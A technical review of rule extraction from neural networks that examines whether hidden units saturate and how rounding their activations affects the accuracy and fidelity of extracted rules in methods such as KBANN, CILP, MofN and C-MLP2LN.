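Towell and Shavlik write that a newly built network makes the same classifications as its rules. They give two intuitive arguments for this and leave the full proofs to an earlier work, which appears to be Towell's thesis, *Symbolic Knowledge and Neural Networks* (1991). One argument uses the rule "if B, C, D and not E, then A", which gives A a bias of 2.5ω. If B, C and D are close to 1 and E is close to 0, A receives about 3ω, which exceeds the bias, so A turns on.

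That argument is sound for a single unit whose inputs are saturated, but it does not show that A will be saturated enough for the unit above it. The tree of seven rules is a counterexample to the general claim at a weight of 4. A proof that covers every rule set therefore has to use larger weights, limit the depth and length of the rules, or treat the units as threshold units.

Artur d'Avila Garcez and Gerson Zaverucha dealt with this problem in CILP, their system for building networks from rules. CILP's units output numbers between −1 and 1. A unit counts as true if its output is above a chosen minimum, A_min, and as false if its output is below −A_min, and no output may fall between the two. Garcez and Zaverucha proved lower bounds on A_min and on the size of the weights.

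The bounds follow from comparing the worst cases. Take a rule with k conditions, all with weight W. If all are true but as weak as the design permits, the unit receives k · W · A_min. If one is false but only just, and all the others are at full strength, it receives (k − 1)W − W · A_min. A bias can separate the two cases only if the first sum is larger, which requires

A_min > (k − 1) / (k + 1)

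The bias goes halfway between the two sums. The weight must then be large enough to bring the unit's own output to at least A_min in the first case and at most −A_min in the second:

W ≥ (2/β) · ln((1 + A_min) / (1 − A_min)) / (k(A_min − 1) + A_min + 1)

Here β is the slope. Disjunctions lead to the same formulas, so for a whole network k is the largest number of conditions in any rule or the largest number of rules with the same conclusion, whichever is greater.

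On a scale from 0 to 1, the first bound requires every distance from saturation to be below 1/(k + 1), the limit found above for "M of these N" rules with the best possible bias. For k = 3, A_min must exceed 0.5. With A_min at 0.8 and a slope of 1, W must be at least 3.66, or about 7.3 for units that output between 0 and 1. With KBANN's biases, the weight would need to be about 8.4 for three links. CILP can use smaller weights because its bias allows for senders that are not fully saturated.

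A CILP network built this way has one hidden layer and applies all the rules once to any true-or-false assignment of its inputs. Its outputs again lie outside the forbidden band, so they can serve as inputs for another round without loss. A long chain of rules then takes several rounds instead of several layers, and errors do not accumulate.

### Why the guarantees may not survive training

All these results concern weights that a person chose, and a proof about the starting network says nothing about the weights after training.

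Small weight changes can take a network outside the range that a proof covers. A first-layer unit in the promoter network starts with a margin of 2 in its closest cases. Each DNA sequence turns on 57 of the 228 input units, one for each position. For a six-letter pattern, at least 51 of those active inputs connect to the unit by light links. If those links all drift by 0.04 in the same direction, the total effect is at least 2.04, which is more than the margin. The extracted rules can take the new weights into account, but the starting margins no longer limit the error that reaches the units above.

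Much larger starting weights would give more protection but make the network harder to train. Backpropagation multiplies the error signal by a(1 − a) at each hidden unit and by the weight of each link it passes through. At a weight of 4 and an activation of 0.881, the product is about 0.42. At a weight of 20 and the corresponding activation, it is about 0.0009, so almost none of the signal reaches the layers below. Towell and Shavlik had a related problem at the output units, whose confident starting answers made mistakes hard to correct under the standard error measure. They switched to cross-entropy, which removes the factor a(1 − a) at the outputs but not at the hidden units.

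Depth makes both problems worse. Shavlik (1994), in *Combining Symbolic and Neural Learning*, notes that networks built from rule bases are often deep, and that backpropagation reputedly works poorly with many hidden layers because the error signal becomes too diffuse. He also recommends letting weights decay towards their starting values during training to preserve the original knowledge. Towell and Shavlik tried a similar penalty that grows as a weight moves away from its starting value, and report that it makes trained networks easier to interpret.

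Such a penalty helps hidden units keep their meanings, but it does not saturate them. If it holds the weights near 4, units with all their conditions true stay near 0.88 even with perfect inputs, and the tree still fails at its third layer. Training without the penalty may enlarge the weights enough to prevent the failure, or it may spread the signal over many links with small weights and reduce the margins further. The construction does not determine which happens, so finding out requires measuring the activations of trained networks.

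## What inspection of trained networks showed about saturation

Running the examples through a trained network and printing the activations shows how saturated its hidden units are. The researchers who relied on the on-or-off assumption inspected their trained networks, but published mostly impressions and very few numbers.

### What Towell, Shavlik and Craven saw

In 1991 Towell and Shavlik wrote that examining trained knowledge-based networks "validates" their assumptions that units are on or off and that they keep their meanings. At the end of the same paper, they restrict MofN to knowledge-based networks because randomly configured networks violate its assumptions. They don't specify which assumptions fail. A randomly configured network has no unit names to preserve, and it may also lack the groups of similar weights that MofN needs, so MofN could fail on it even if every hidden unit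 were saturated.

In 1993 Towell and Shavlik cited their examination of trained networks only to support the claim that units keep their meanings. They now defended the on-or-off assumption by saying that the sigmoid could be made steeper. They did not explain why they changed their defence, and the change does not necessarily mean that they had found unsaturated units. But the new defence adds no evidence about how close activations are to 0 or 1 after ordinary training.

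Towell and colleagues trained a splice-junction network that combined units built from the textbook rules with five added "cone units" whose weights started near zero. Each cone unit covered 20 of the 60 letters in a DNA sequence and overlapped its neighbours by half. After training, the activations of the rule-based units were almost always close to 0 or 1. Those of the cone units were less likely to be close to either value, and the researchers occasionally had to steepen these units' sigmoids step by step during training before MofN could treat them as threshold units.

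Both kinds of unit were trained the same way on the same examples, so the starting weights are a likely cause of the difference. But the experiment was not controlled, because the cone units also had different connections, each feeding a single output unit directly, and had to learn whatever the textbook rules lacked.

Training could not have changed some of the units from the rules, because the researchers froze the weights and biases of units that encode definitions. A unit for "this position holds A or G" is presumably one of them. If it had KBANN's usual weight of 4, its activation would be 0.881 for a sequence with a suitable letter and 0.119 for any other, both before and after training. Whether those values are "near" 0 or 1 depends on the cutoff, and none of the three papers gives a cutoff, any activations, or the number of networks that the researchers examined. The abstract of Towell's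 thesis gives no activations either.

### Ways to measure saturation

The simplest measure of saturation is the share of activations, across all hidden units and examples, that lie within a cutoff distance of 0 or 1, such as 0.05. The result depends heavily on the cutoff. The frozen unit just described would score 0 per cent with a cutoff of 0.1 and 100 per cent with a cutoff of 0.2.

The mean distance from saturation needs no cutoff. It is 0 if every activation is at either end of its range and 0.5 if every activation is in the middle.

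Anna Rakitianskaia and Andries Engelbrecht (2015), in *Measuring Saturation in Neural Networks*, proposed a binned measure that also allows comparisons between sigmoids with different output ranges. It first rescales every activation to run from −1 to 1, which for a logistic unit means g = 2a − 1. It then divides that range into B equal bins and computes

φ_B = Σ_b |ḡ_b| · f_b / Σ_b f_b

Here f_b is the number of values in bin b and ḡ_b is their average. The measure approaches 1 as the activations move to the ends of their range and 0 as they move to the middle.

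The following example compares the three measures on two invented units, each with activations for ten inputs. The calculations in this and the other worked examples below are original to this report.

| | Unit P | Unit Q |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | four at 0.01, four at 0.99, two at 0.45 | five at 0.10, five at 0.90 |
| Share within 0.05 of 0 or 1 | 80% | 0% |
| Mean distance from saturation | 0.098 | 0.100 |
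| φ with ten bins | 0.804 | 0.800 |

For P, the eight extreme values each contribute 0.98 to the binned measure and the two middle values each contribute 0.10, so φ is (8 × 0.98 + 2 × 0.10) / 10. With an even number of bins, no bin mixes values from both sides of the middle, so φ is always 1 minus twice the mean distance from saturation. The two measures therefore carry the same information for logistic units.

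Q can be more suitable for rule extraction than P, even though the share makes P look far better. Suppose the 2-of-3 unit Z has only its three heavy links, from A, C and F. If all three behave like Q, the rule for Z is always right, because every input is less than 0.107 from 0 or 1. If they behave like P, A may be at 0.99 while C and F are at 0.45, and Z then turns on although its rule is false. An average can hide a single large distance that causes an error, and none of these measures accounts for the weights on the outgoing links.

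How saturated a unit appears also depends on which examples are inspected. Before training, a KBANN unit for a six-letter DNA pattern, with weights of 4, has an activation below 0.003 if four or fewer letters match, 0.119 if five match, and 0.881 if all six match. In random DNA with all four letters equally common, only 19 of the 4,096 possible sequences match five or more letters, so the activation is below 0.003 on the other 99.5 per cent. A researcher who browsed these activations would correctly report that the unit is almost always saturated, but the unsaturated cases are all complete matches or near misses, where the unit's classification is most in doubt.

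### Estimating saturation from the weights

In *Template-Based Algorithms for Connectionist Rule Extraction*, Alexander and Mozer published numbers relevant to saturation, but calculated them from weights rather than activations. Their method compares each unit's weights with templates. A template is the set of weights a unit would have if it computed a particular rule exactly, with one free parameter, p, that sets the overall scale.

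Their units output values between −1 and 1, and the bias is added to the weighted sum instead of subtracted. In the template for "M of these N conditions", each of the N relevant links has a weight of p, or −p if its condition is negated. All other links have a weight of 0, and the bias is (1 + N − 2M)p.

The scale p is the size of the net input in the two cases where the unit comes closest to giving the wrong answer. If every input is −1 or 1 and exactly M conditions are true, the weighted sum is (2M − N)p, and adding the bias gives a net input of p. If only M − 1 conditions are true, the net input is −p. When p is small, the activation in both cases lies in the middle of the sigmoid, where the curve is almost straight. Alexander and Mozer warn that a small p undermines the assumption that units pass on Boolean outputs.

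The extraction takes three steps:

1. For each M and N, the method builds at most one template, using the N links with the largest weights. A unit with ten inputs needs only 30 templates, although it has 393,660 possible rules of this kind.
2. It sets p to the value p* that brings the template as close as possible to the actual weights.
3. It chooses the template with the smallest remaining distance and reads off its rule.

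The best scale for a template comes from the formula

p* = (Σ |w_j| + (1 + N − 2M) · b) / (N + (1 + N − 2M)²)

where the sum covers the N chosen links and b is the unit's actual bias. The extraction error is the squared distance between the chosen template and the actual weights, as a percentage of the squared length of the weight vector (with the bias included in both).

Suppose a unit has weights of 5.8, 6.1, 6.4 and 0.5 and a bias of 0. The nearest template is "2 of the first 3", with a p* of 6.1 and an extraction error of 0.4 per cent. Dividing all the weights by ten leaves the rule and the error unchanged but lowers p* to 0.61. A logistic unit with a net input of 0.61 has an activation of only 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is far from saturated. A low extraction error is therefore not evidence of saturation.

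Alexander and Mozer report both numbers for four small logic problems, averaged over ten training runs with different starting weights.

| Problem | Hidden units | p*, hidden | p*, output | Error, hidden | Error, output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule plus exception | 2 | 2.72 | 6.15 | 0.8% | 1.3% |
| Exclusive-or, direct links from inputs to output | 1 | 5.68 | 4.40 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Exclusive-or, strictly layered | 2 | 4.34 | 5.68 | 0.4% | 1.0% |
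| Negation | 3 | 5.40 | 5.17 | 0.2% | 2.2% |

The extracted rules classified every pattern correctly. Only the negation network had a training penalty for intermediate hidden activations, so the other three became fairly saturated under ordinary backpropagation. If the symmetric sigmoid is a rescaled logistic function, a p* of 2.72 corresponds to an activation of 0.94 on the scale from 0 to 1, and 4.34 corresponds to 0.99. These results are evidence against any general claim that networks without starting rules fail to saturate. But the networks are tiny, and the researchers trained them on every possible input, usually until each output was within 0.05 of its target. The average p* can also be high even when one unit has a low p*.

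For larger tasks they compared only the accuracy of the networks and the rules. On two of the three MONK's problems, a set of artificial benchmarks with 432 examples, the networks had two or three hidden units, and both the networks and their rules were 100 per cent correct. On the third, both scored 97.2 per cent.

The rules lost the most accuracy on the promoter data, where they classified 87.6 per cent of test examples correctly against the network's 94.2. The loss must come from replacing the unit's actual weights with a template's. Rounding hidden activations cannot explain it, because the extracted description was a single rule that went directly from the DNA letters to the answer. A rule for predicting the party of members of Congress from their votes also used only inputs, and it scored 95.9 per cent against the network's 95.7.

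Of these three real-world cases, only the breast-cancer network had rules that involved hidden units. Its rules were correct on 95.2 per cent of test examples, compared with 95.8 per cent for the network itself. But Alexander and Mozer briefly retrained the output unit after extracting the hidden units' rules, which may have compensated for some of the errors in those rules. The small loss of accuracy therefore doesn't show that the hidden units were saturated.

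### Craven's objection

Craven, who had worked on the splice-junction network, later took a much less favourable view of the assumption. In *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (1996), he argued that hidden units in trained networks often have graded activations, so threshold units approximate them poorly. He added that the assumption often fails even for output units, especially when there are several classes and the network chooses the one with the most active output. If three outputs are at 0.45, 0.30 and 0.10, the network chooses the first class, but rules that count an output as on only above 0.5 choose none.

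Craven cites no measurements for his claim about hidden units, which he uses to argue for his own black-box method, Trepan. The favourable reports of 1991 likewise came from researchers whose method needed saturation. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because Towell and Shavlik were describing networks built from rules, while Craven was describing trained networks in general. The cone units suggest that this difference affects saturation.

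Craven also points out that very large networks sometimes predict best, and that trained networks often use many hidden units to represent a smaller number of features. This makes intermediate activations more plausible. Ten units that each move from 0.4 to 0.6, with outgoing weights of 2, change the next unit's weighted sum by 4. One unit that moves from 0 to 1 with an outgoing weight of 4 has the same effect. A network with only one or two hidden units, like those in the logic problems, has much less room to spread a feature across units.

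### Why ordinary training leaves units unsaturated

Hidden units with small starting weights begin near the middle of the sigmoid. Each cone unit has 20 active inputs, one for each letter it covers. If every weight is between -0.05 and 0.05 and the bias is 0, the net input is between -1 and 1 and the activation is between 0.27 and 0.73. For the activation to reach 0.95, the weights on the active inputs would have to rise together to an average of about 0.15, or a few would have to become much larger than the rest. Backpropagation makes such changes only if they reduce the error at the outputs.

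Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at each training step, works against saturation. Towell and Shavlik multiplied every weight by 0.99999 after each example, which they called "very gentle", and presented each example up to 500 times. At that limit, a weight of 4 that received no other changes would shrink to about 2.5 in the promoter task, which had about 95 training examples, and to 0.04 in the splice-junction task, which had 900. These are worst cases, because training could stop much earlier and the error signal can maintain the weights that the task needs. If the weights and bias of a promoter conjunction all shrank by the worst-case proportion, its activation with every condition just met would fall from 0.88 to 0.78.

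Towell and Shavlik used weight decay because Geoffrey Hinton had recommended it for making networks easier to interpret. It reduces the many links with small weights that extracted rules leave out. Weight decay can therefore reduce errors from leaving out those links while making errors from rounded activations more likely. It does not necessarily make rounding errors more likely, since Alexander and Mozer used it on the hidden units in both MONK's problems where their rules were perfect.

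Training can also stop before hidden units reach the ends of the curve, because Towell and Shavlik's tolerance of 0.20 applies only to the outputs. Suppose an output unit has a bias of 4 and a link of weight 8 from a hidden unit that is at 0.7 for positive examples and 0.3 for negative ones. The net inputs are 1.6 and −1.6, and the outputs are 0.83 and 0.17. Training would stop there, with the hidden unit still at least 0.3 from either end. In their 1991 experiments, Towell and Shavlik also set aside a tenth of the data to decide when to stop training to prevent overfitting, which could end it even earlier. The stricter tolerance of 0.05 in the logic problems may be one reason for the high p* values there.

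### Whether an unsaturated unit changes an answer

The hidden unit in that example is unsaturated, but a rule that treats 0.7 as true and 0.3 as false still gives the same outputs as the network.

The effect can differ between two links from the same unit. Suppose a hidden unit at 0.7 feeds two KBANN units through links of weight 4. One is a disjunction with a bias of 2 and no other active inputs. It receives 2.8 and turns on, as its rule requires. The other is a conjunction with a bias of 6, and its second condition is also at 0.7. It receives 5.6 and stays off, although its rule is satisfied.

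A list of activations cannot show whether a fractional activation affects the network's answer. To find out, a researcher has to round the activation to 0 or 1, leave the weights and biases unchanged, and run the same example through the network again. If the answer changes, the on-or-off assumption has caused an error on that example. Neither Towell and Shavlik nor Alexander and Mozer report such a test.

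## What rule-extraction experiments showed about the cost of the assumption

In 1993 Towell and Shavlik measured how well complete sets of extracted rules performed. Rounding the hidden activations is only one of several steps in extracting them, so their figures show how the whole extraction affected performance.

### Accuracy and fidelity on the DNA tasks

The promoter task had 106 examples, half of them promoters. For splice junctions, the researchers picked 1,000 of the 3,190 examples at random because they could not process them all. On each task they ran tenfold cross-validation ten times. Each run split the examples into ten parts and trained ten networks, each on nine parts, with a different part held out for testing.

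On promoters, the accuracy of MofN's rules on the test examples differed only slightly from that of the networks they came from, and not statistically significantly. The rules were significantly more accurate than those from SUBSET and from C4.5, a standard program that learns decision trees directly from examples. On splice junctions, the networks, MofN and C4.5 did not differ significantly in accuracy, while SUBSET was much less accurate.

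Fidelity, the share of examples on which the rules and the network give the same answer, was measured on the training examples.

| Task and method | All training examples | Where the network was right | Where the network was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splice junctions, SUBSET | 86% | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| Splice junctions, MofN | 93% | 0.95 | 0.31 |
| Promoters, SUBSET | 87% | 0.90 | 0.24 |
| Promoters, MofN | 99% | 0.98 | 0.10 |

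MofN's rules agreed with the network on 99 per cent of the promoter training examples, which is all but about one of the roughly 95 in each training set. On splice junctions they agreed on 93 per cent, leaving about 63 disagreements in 900 examples. The original textbook rules, before any training or extraction, classify 50 per cent of the promoter examples and 61 per cent of the splice-junction examples correctly, so they would agree with a perfect network at those same rates.

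The figures in the last row are slightly inconsistent. Overall agreement is a weighted average of the two columns to its right, so it can't be 99 per cent if those are 0.98 and 0.10. Rounding could explain this only if the networks made almost no training errors, but the SUBSET row, which comes from the same networks, implies errors on 3 to 6 per cent of the examples. The 99 per cent is therefore best read as "very high".

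The low figures in the last column are based on few examples. On splice junctions, the table implies that the networks misclassified only about 2 to 4 per cent of their training examples. The promoter task has two possible answers, so whenever the rules disagree with a wrong network, the rules are right. MofN's promoter rules thus corrected about 90 per cent of the networks' training mistakes. One likely reason is that MofN retrains the biases with backpropagation, which normally pulls the outputs towards the correct answers rather than the original network's outputs. SUBSET has no such step, yet its rules also disagreed with the networks on most of the examples the networks got wrong. Perhaps many of these were borderline cases that a small change to the network would reverse, but the published figures can't confirm this.

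### Rules that were more accurate than their network

Towell and Shavlik used the MONK's problems, which have 432 possible examples, to compare extracted rules with a known correct answer. In the first problem, a figure is a monk if its head and body have the same shape or its jacket is red. In the second, exactly two of six conditions must hold.

The researchers built networks from damaged versions of these rules. They deleted conditions, added useless ones or swapped one condition for another, then trained each network on a small share of the 432 examples and extracted rules with both methods. If the network or either rule set misclassified any of the 432, they started again with a slightly larger training set. They repeated the procedure 25 times for each kind of damage. The networks could not learn the training data for seven versions of the second problem, which left 13 cases.

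In all but one case, MofN's rules became perfect with fewer training examples than the network needed. On the first problem, MofN recovered the original rules in four of five cases, and on the second it did so every time it learned the concept. SUBSET usually needed more examples than either MofN or the network. In one case its rules never became perfect, although the network reliably learned the concept from half the population.

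This is good evidence that a method can find the correct rules despite the on-or-off assumption, but poor evidence that the rules describe the network. If the rules classify all 432 examples correctly and the network classifies 420 correctly, fidelity is 97.2 per cent, and the rules are right wherever the two disagree. In every case where MofN succeeded and the network did not, the network was perfect on its training examples but made errors on others because of chance correlations among low-weight links that MofN had removed.

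In DNA experiments that preceded their 1991 paper, Towell and Shavlik found the rules significantly more accurate than the networks on both tasks. They then changed the training to reduce overfitting, in which a network learns accidental features of its training examples. The networks became more accurate, and the significant difference disappeared. The accuracy of the rules hardly changed, so it alone would have given little sign that the networks were different.

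Accuracy also puts only loose limits on fidelity. With two possible answers, if a network is right on a share p of the examples and its rules are right on a share q, they agree on a share between |p + q − 1| and 1 − |p − q|. If both are right on 90 per cent of the examples, they agree on between 80 and 100 per cent.

### Why the figures do not isolate rounding

SUBSET comes closest to testing plain rounding, because it keeps the original weights and biases. But the researchers capped the number of positive sets it could find per unit and the number of cancelling negative sets for each positive set. Even if every unit is perfectly saturated, a missing positive set causes errors of omission and a missing negative set causes errors of commission.

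The limit mattered a great deal. In the cross-validation runs, SUBSET extracted an average of 322 rules for promoters. Judging by its fidelity figures, these rules were right on about 90 per cent of the training examples. To get a set short enough to print, Towell and Shavlik lowered the limits and obtained 36 rules from a network trained on all the examples, but these were wrong on about a quarter of them. The comparison is rough because the two sets come from different networks, but a tighter limit alone could easily account for an error as large as SUBSET's entire 13 per cent disagreement rate.

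MofN has no such limit, but it averages weights, drops links and retrains the biases before it extracts any rules, so the rules describe the altered network. A fidelity of 93 or 99 per cent therefore shows that the combined changes did little harm on the training examples after the biases were retrained to compensate. The hidden units of the original network could still have been far from saturated.

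Training had also simplified the promoter problem. A network trained on all 106 examples learned to ignore the conditions on DNA shape, and MofN's top-level rule needed only the two binding sites. With fewer hidden conclusions to combine, rounding errors had less opportunity to build up.

Towell and Shavlik attributed most of the errors to omitted low-weight links, which fits the MONK's results. But they did not test the network with the same links removed and the hidden activations left unrounded, so rounding may also have contributed.

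### MofN on ordinary networks

Ordinary networks start from random weights instead of rules, and Towell had reported in his thesis that MofN did not extract small, accurate rule sets from them. In *Learning Symbolic Rules Using Artificial Neural Networks*, Craven and Shavlik (1993) tried again with networks trained by soft weight-sharing. Steven Nowlan and Geoffrey Hinton had developed this technique, described in *Adaptive Soft Weight Tying using Gaussian Mixtures*, to improve predictions on new examples. Craven and Shavlik used it to make rules easier to extract, as they explain in *Understanding Neural Networks via Rule Extraction and Pruning*.

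Soft weight-sharing adds a penalty to the training error:

C = λE − Σ_i log( Σ_j π_j · p_j(w_i) )

E is the usual error and λ controls how much it counts. Each p_j is a bell curve over possible weight values, and π_j is its share of the mixture. The penalty on a weight is small if the weight lies near the centre of one of the curves, so training pulls the weights into groups. Training adjusts the centres and widths of the curves at the same time. Craven gave every hidden and output unit five curves of its own, because MofN needs groups among the links into each unit.

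The penalty acts on weights and does not directly constrain activations, so a unit whose weights are all 0.3 meets it as well as one whose weights are all 6. Craven handled activations with MofN's usual method, which replaces each logistic function with a threshold when deciding which links to drop, then retrains the biases. He lists the need for near-threshold sigmoids as a limitation of the method but does not report how close they were to thresholds.

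His thesis includes results for promoters and for NETtalk, an English pronunciation task that here has five classes. These results come from test examples, unlike the 1993 fidelity figures.

| | NETtalk | Promoters |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the networks | 87.0% | 92.1% |
| Accuracy of MofN's rules | 83.0% | 88.9% |
| Accuracy of C4.5's rules | 79.9% | 86.5% |
| Fidelity of MofN's rules | 91.5% | 89.3% |
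| Fidelity of Trepan's trees | 92.1% | 91.7% |

On promoters, MofN's rules were 3.2 points less accurate than the networks but disagreed with them on 10.7 per cent of the examples. Because there are only two classes, either the network or the rules must be right whenever they disagree. The network was therefore right and the rules wrong on about 7 per cent of the examples, and the reverse was true on about 4 per cent. Comparing accuracy alone would miss more than two-thirds of the disagreement.

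Trepan, which ignores the hidden units, disagreed with the same networks on about 8 per cent of the examples in both tasks. Its advantage over MofN was significant only on promoters. A fidelity near 90 per cent is therefore not, by itself, evidence that rounding caused errors, since a readable description of a network can lose that much fidelity for other reasons.

Two further details make these numbers hard to use as evidence about hidden units. Craven used cross-validation to choose whether each network had 20, 15, 10, 5 or no hidden units, and any network with none had no hidden activations to round. He also repeated the extraction on networks trained without soft weight-sharing. The rules for promoters were essentially the same, and those for NETtalk were just as accurate (83.1 per cent) but contained about 108 more conditions in total. So MofN worked on ordinary networks, despite the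 earlier warning that such networks violate its assumptions. Grouping the weights seems to have affected the length of the rules more than their accuracy.

### When new biases cannot repair the rounding

MofN's bias retraining can undo some of the damage from rounding, but not always. A small hypothetical network has two hidden units, each with a bias of 1.5 and three binary inputs with weights of 1. Its output unit has a bias of 1 and weights of 10 from the first hidden unit and −10 from the second.

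A hidden unit has an activation of 0.18, 0.38, 0.62 or 0.82 when 0, 1, 2 or 3 of its inputs are on. The output unit compares the two hidden activations and is on exactly when more inputs are on in the first group than in the second. Rounding the hidden units preserves only whether at least two inputs in each group are on. The output then misses the cases with one input on in the first group and none in the second, and those with three on in the first and two in the second. These make up 6 of the 64 possible inputs, so fidelity falls to 90.6 per cent, even though the rule for each hidden unit is exactly right and no link has been dropped.

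With these weights, no choice of biases gets more than 58 of the 64 inputs right, because a threshold unit with equal weights can separate its possible counts at only one point, while the comparison needs all four counts.

Maass, Schnitger and Sontag proved in *On the Computational Power of Sigmoid versus Boolean Threshold Circuits* that two-layer networks with a fixed number of sigmoid units can compute some Boolean functions that threshold networks of the same kind can't. Sigmoid and threshold networks compute the same functions if their depth is fixed and their weights and number of units can grow polynomially with the number of inputs. Replacing each sigmoid unit with a single threshold unit can therefore lose a function that a larger threshold network could compute. The theorem doesn't address how often backpropagation finds solutions that depend on graded activations.

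### Rounding one layer at a time

A researcher could separate the causes by starting from the trained network and making one change at a time. The first three steps don't require any rules.

1. Record the network's answer and all its hidden activations on every example.
2. Round the activations of one hidden layer to 0 or 1, leave all weights and biases alone, and let the layers above compute their outputs as usual. Record how often the final answer stays the same. Restore the layer and repeat with the next.
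3. Round the first hidden layer, then the first two, and so on until every hidden layer is rounded. The final fidelity is what a complete, unlimited SUBSET search would achieve.
4. Group and average the weights, drop links and retrain the biases, with a new measurement after each change.
5. Go back to the original network and make the changes from step 4 without rounding anything.

Steps 2 and 3 are both necessary because the losses from different layers do not add up. In the three-layer tree of two-condition rules with weights of 4, the output is 0.48 when all eight inputs are on. Rounding only the first layer raises it to 0.74, and rounding only the second raises it to 0.88. Either change alone reverses the answer, and making both changes still produces only one reversed answer.

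Step 5 is included because errors from rounding and pruning can cancel out. For example, when A and C are at 0.85, F is at 0 and one of the light links is on, the inputs to unit Z sum to 11.47. This exceeds Z's bias of 10.9, so Z is on. Dropping the light link lowers the sum to 10.37 and turns Z off. Rounding A and C then raises it to 12.2 and turns Z on again. The finished rule agrees with the original unit, so testing only that rule would not reveal an error in either step.

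Fidelity also depends on which examples are used to measure it. Testing on the training examples favours MofN, because it uses them to decide which links to drop and to set the new biases, so fidelity on held-out examples is more informative. With only 106 promoter sequences, one changed answer moves the result by almost a percentage point. Sequences that barely match or barely miss a rule would make a more demanding test. A researcher can generate thousands of them, because measuring fidelity requires only the network's answer, not the biologically correct one.

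## Training networks so that hidden units saturate

Rounding a hidden unit's output to 0 or 1 changes it very little if it is already close to one of those values. Several researchers therefore trained the network until its hidden units were close to 0 or 1, instead of changing the extraction method. Such training can also change the network's answers. This matters a great deal to someone who wants to understand a network already in use, because the rules then describe a modified copy, but much less to someone who only wants good rules for a task. The calculations in the examples below are original.

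### Steepening the sigmoid and retraining the biases

MofN raises the sigmoid's slope to 5 or more when it retrains the biases. Towell and Shavlik explain that averaging weights and dropping links can change when a unit is active, so the altered network can have a much higher error rate than the original trained network.

Steepening can do the same damage by itself. Suppose a conjunction has a bias of 6 and links of weight 4 from two hidden units. On one input both hidden units are at 0.7, so the conjunction receives 5.6 and is off. On another both are at 0.95, so it receives 7.6 and is on. Raising the slope of the hidden units to 5 moves 0.7 to 0.986 and 0.95 to almost exactly 1. The conjunction now receives 7.9 and 8.0, so it is on for both inputs. Its output for the first input has changed even though the weights are the same and neither hidden unit has crossed 0.5.

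New biases can fix this. Activations of 0.7 and 0.95 come from net inputs of 0.85 and 2.94. If the bias of each hidden unit rises by 1.9, the net inputs become −1.05 and 1.04, and at a slope of 5 the activations are 0.005 and 0.995. The conjunction is again off in the first case and on in the second. Retraining has raised the original activation at which a hidden unit counts as on from 0.5 to 0.87.

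The repair fails if the same hidden units also feed a disjunction with a bias of 2, because an activation of 0.7 must then count as on for the disjunction but off for the conjunction.

Towell and Shavlik report that the retraining takes a reasonably short time, because the network usually has less than a tenth of its links left by then and only the biases can change. But a slope of 5 does not guarantee saturation, since a unit with a net input of 0.2 has an activation of only 0.73.

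### A penalty on activations in the middle

Masumi Ishikawa's "structural learning with forgetting" builds the preference for saturated units into training. Ishikawa and Yamamoto (1994), in *Discovery of Rules and Generalization by Structural Learning of Neural Networks*, start from the complaint that the hidden units of networks trained by backpropagation are very hard to interpret. The "forgetting" is a form of weight decay that shrinks every weight by the same small amount at each step, so that links the task does not need fade to zero. Ishikawa's method can also add a penalty on hidden activations to the training error:

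c · Σ_i min(h_i, 1 − h_i)

Here h_i is the activation of hidden unit i and c controls the strength of the penalty. Each term is a unit's distance from saturation, which is what matters for rounding, and training now reduces it directly. Forgetting alone, like other forms of weight decay, would tend to work against saturation.

The penalty's slope has the same size, c, at every activation h on either side of 0.5. Backpropagation multiplies this slope by the sigmoid's derivative, h(1 − h), to get the push on a unit's net input. The push is close to 0.25c near an activation of 0.5, 0.09c at 0.9 and only 0.0099c at 0.99, so the penalty moves units near 0.5 much faster than nearly saturated ones.

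The penalty pushes a unit's activation towards 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. If the activation is 0.45 on an example where the unit should be on, the penalty moves it towards 0, and only the output error can move it back. A large penalty coefficient c early in training can therefore fix a unit's response before the network has learned what the unit should detect.

Ishikawa and Yamamoto demonstrated the method on a database of mushrooms, where it found Boolean functions that separate edible from poisonous ones. This is an easy test, because short rules about features such as smell classify most of the mushrooms correctly. The result shows that the method can find simple rules when they exist, but not how much accuracy a network would lose on a task where graded activations help.

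### Steepening in stages, with weights of 0, 1 or −1

The MLP2LN method turns a multilayer perceptron, another name for a feedforward network of this kind, into a "logical network". Duch, Adamczak and colleagues (2000), in *Neural methods of knowledge extraction*, describe a version called C-MLP2LN that adds hidden units one at a time. It constrains the weights as well as the activations. Its training error is

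E = E₀ + (λ₁/2) · Σ w² + (λ₂/2) · Σ w²(w − 1)²(w + 1)²

E₀ is the ordinary squared error. The λ₁ term is weight decay, which removes links. The λ₂ term is zero when a weight is exactly 0, 1 or −1 and positive everywhere else. Between 0 and 1 it peaks at a weight of 0.577, so it pushes smaller positive weights towards 0 and larger ones towards 1.

Training for each class goes through these steps:

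1. Create one hidden unit, with a slope of 1, a λ₁ of 0.00001 and a λ₂ of 0.
2. Train as long as the error falls. Then multiply λ₁ by ten, add 1 to the slope and train again. Repeat until the error rises sharply.
3. Lower λ₁ slightly until the error returns to its previous value.
4. Give λ₂ the value of λ₁ and set λ₁ to 0. Train while slowly raising λ₂ and the slope, until every remaining weight is within 0.05 of 0, 1 or −1.
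5. Round the weights to those values and set the slope to about 1,000.
6. Write down the rules for the unit, freeze it, and train a new one on the remaining data.

The procedure ends when it has classified all the data correctly or when the number of rules starts to grow sharply, which Duch and colleagues take as a sign of overfitting. They switch off weight decay halfway through because small weights keep a unit on the nearly straight part of the sigmoid, and logical rules need sharp boundaries.

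With weights of 0, 1 and −1, a unit counts conditions. The tutorial *Understanding the data* shows this on the iris data, a standard set of 150 flowers from three species. The unit for versicolor has weights of 1 from "petal length is medium" and "petal width is medium" and a threshold of 2, so it turns on only if both conditions hold. The unit for setosa has weights of 1 from "petal length is small" and "petal width is small" and a threshold of 1, so either condition is enough to turn it on. Together with a similar rule for virginica, these rules classify 98 per cent of the flowers correctly. According to the tutorial, the solution may be brittle because the boundary for setosa lies too close to the data.

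If a counting unit's bias lies halfway between two whole numbers, its net input is always at least 0.5 from zero. At a slope of 5, the activation can be as low as 0.92 when the unit is on, but at a slope of 1,000 it is indistinguishable from 1. Rounding the weights introduces a separate error. If ten active links each change by 0.05 in the same direction, the sum shifts by 0.5, which can bring the net input to zero.

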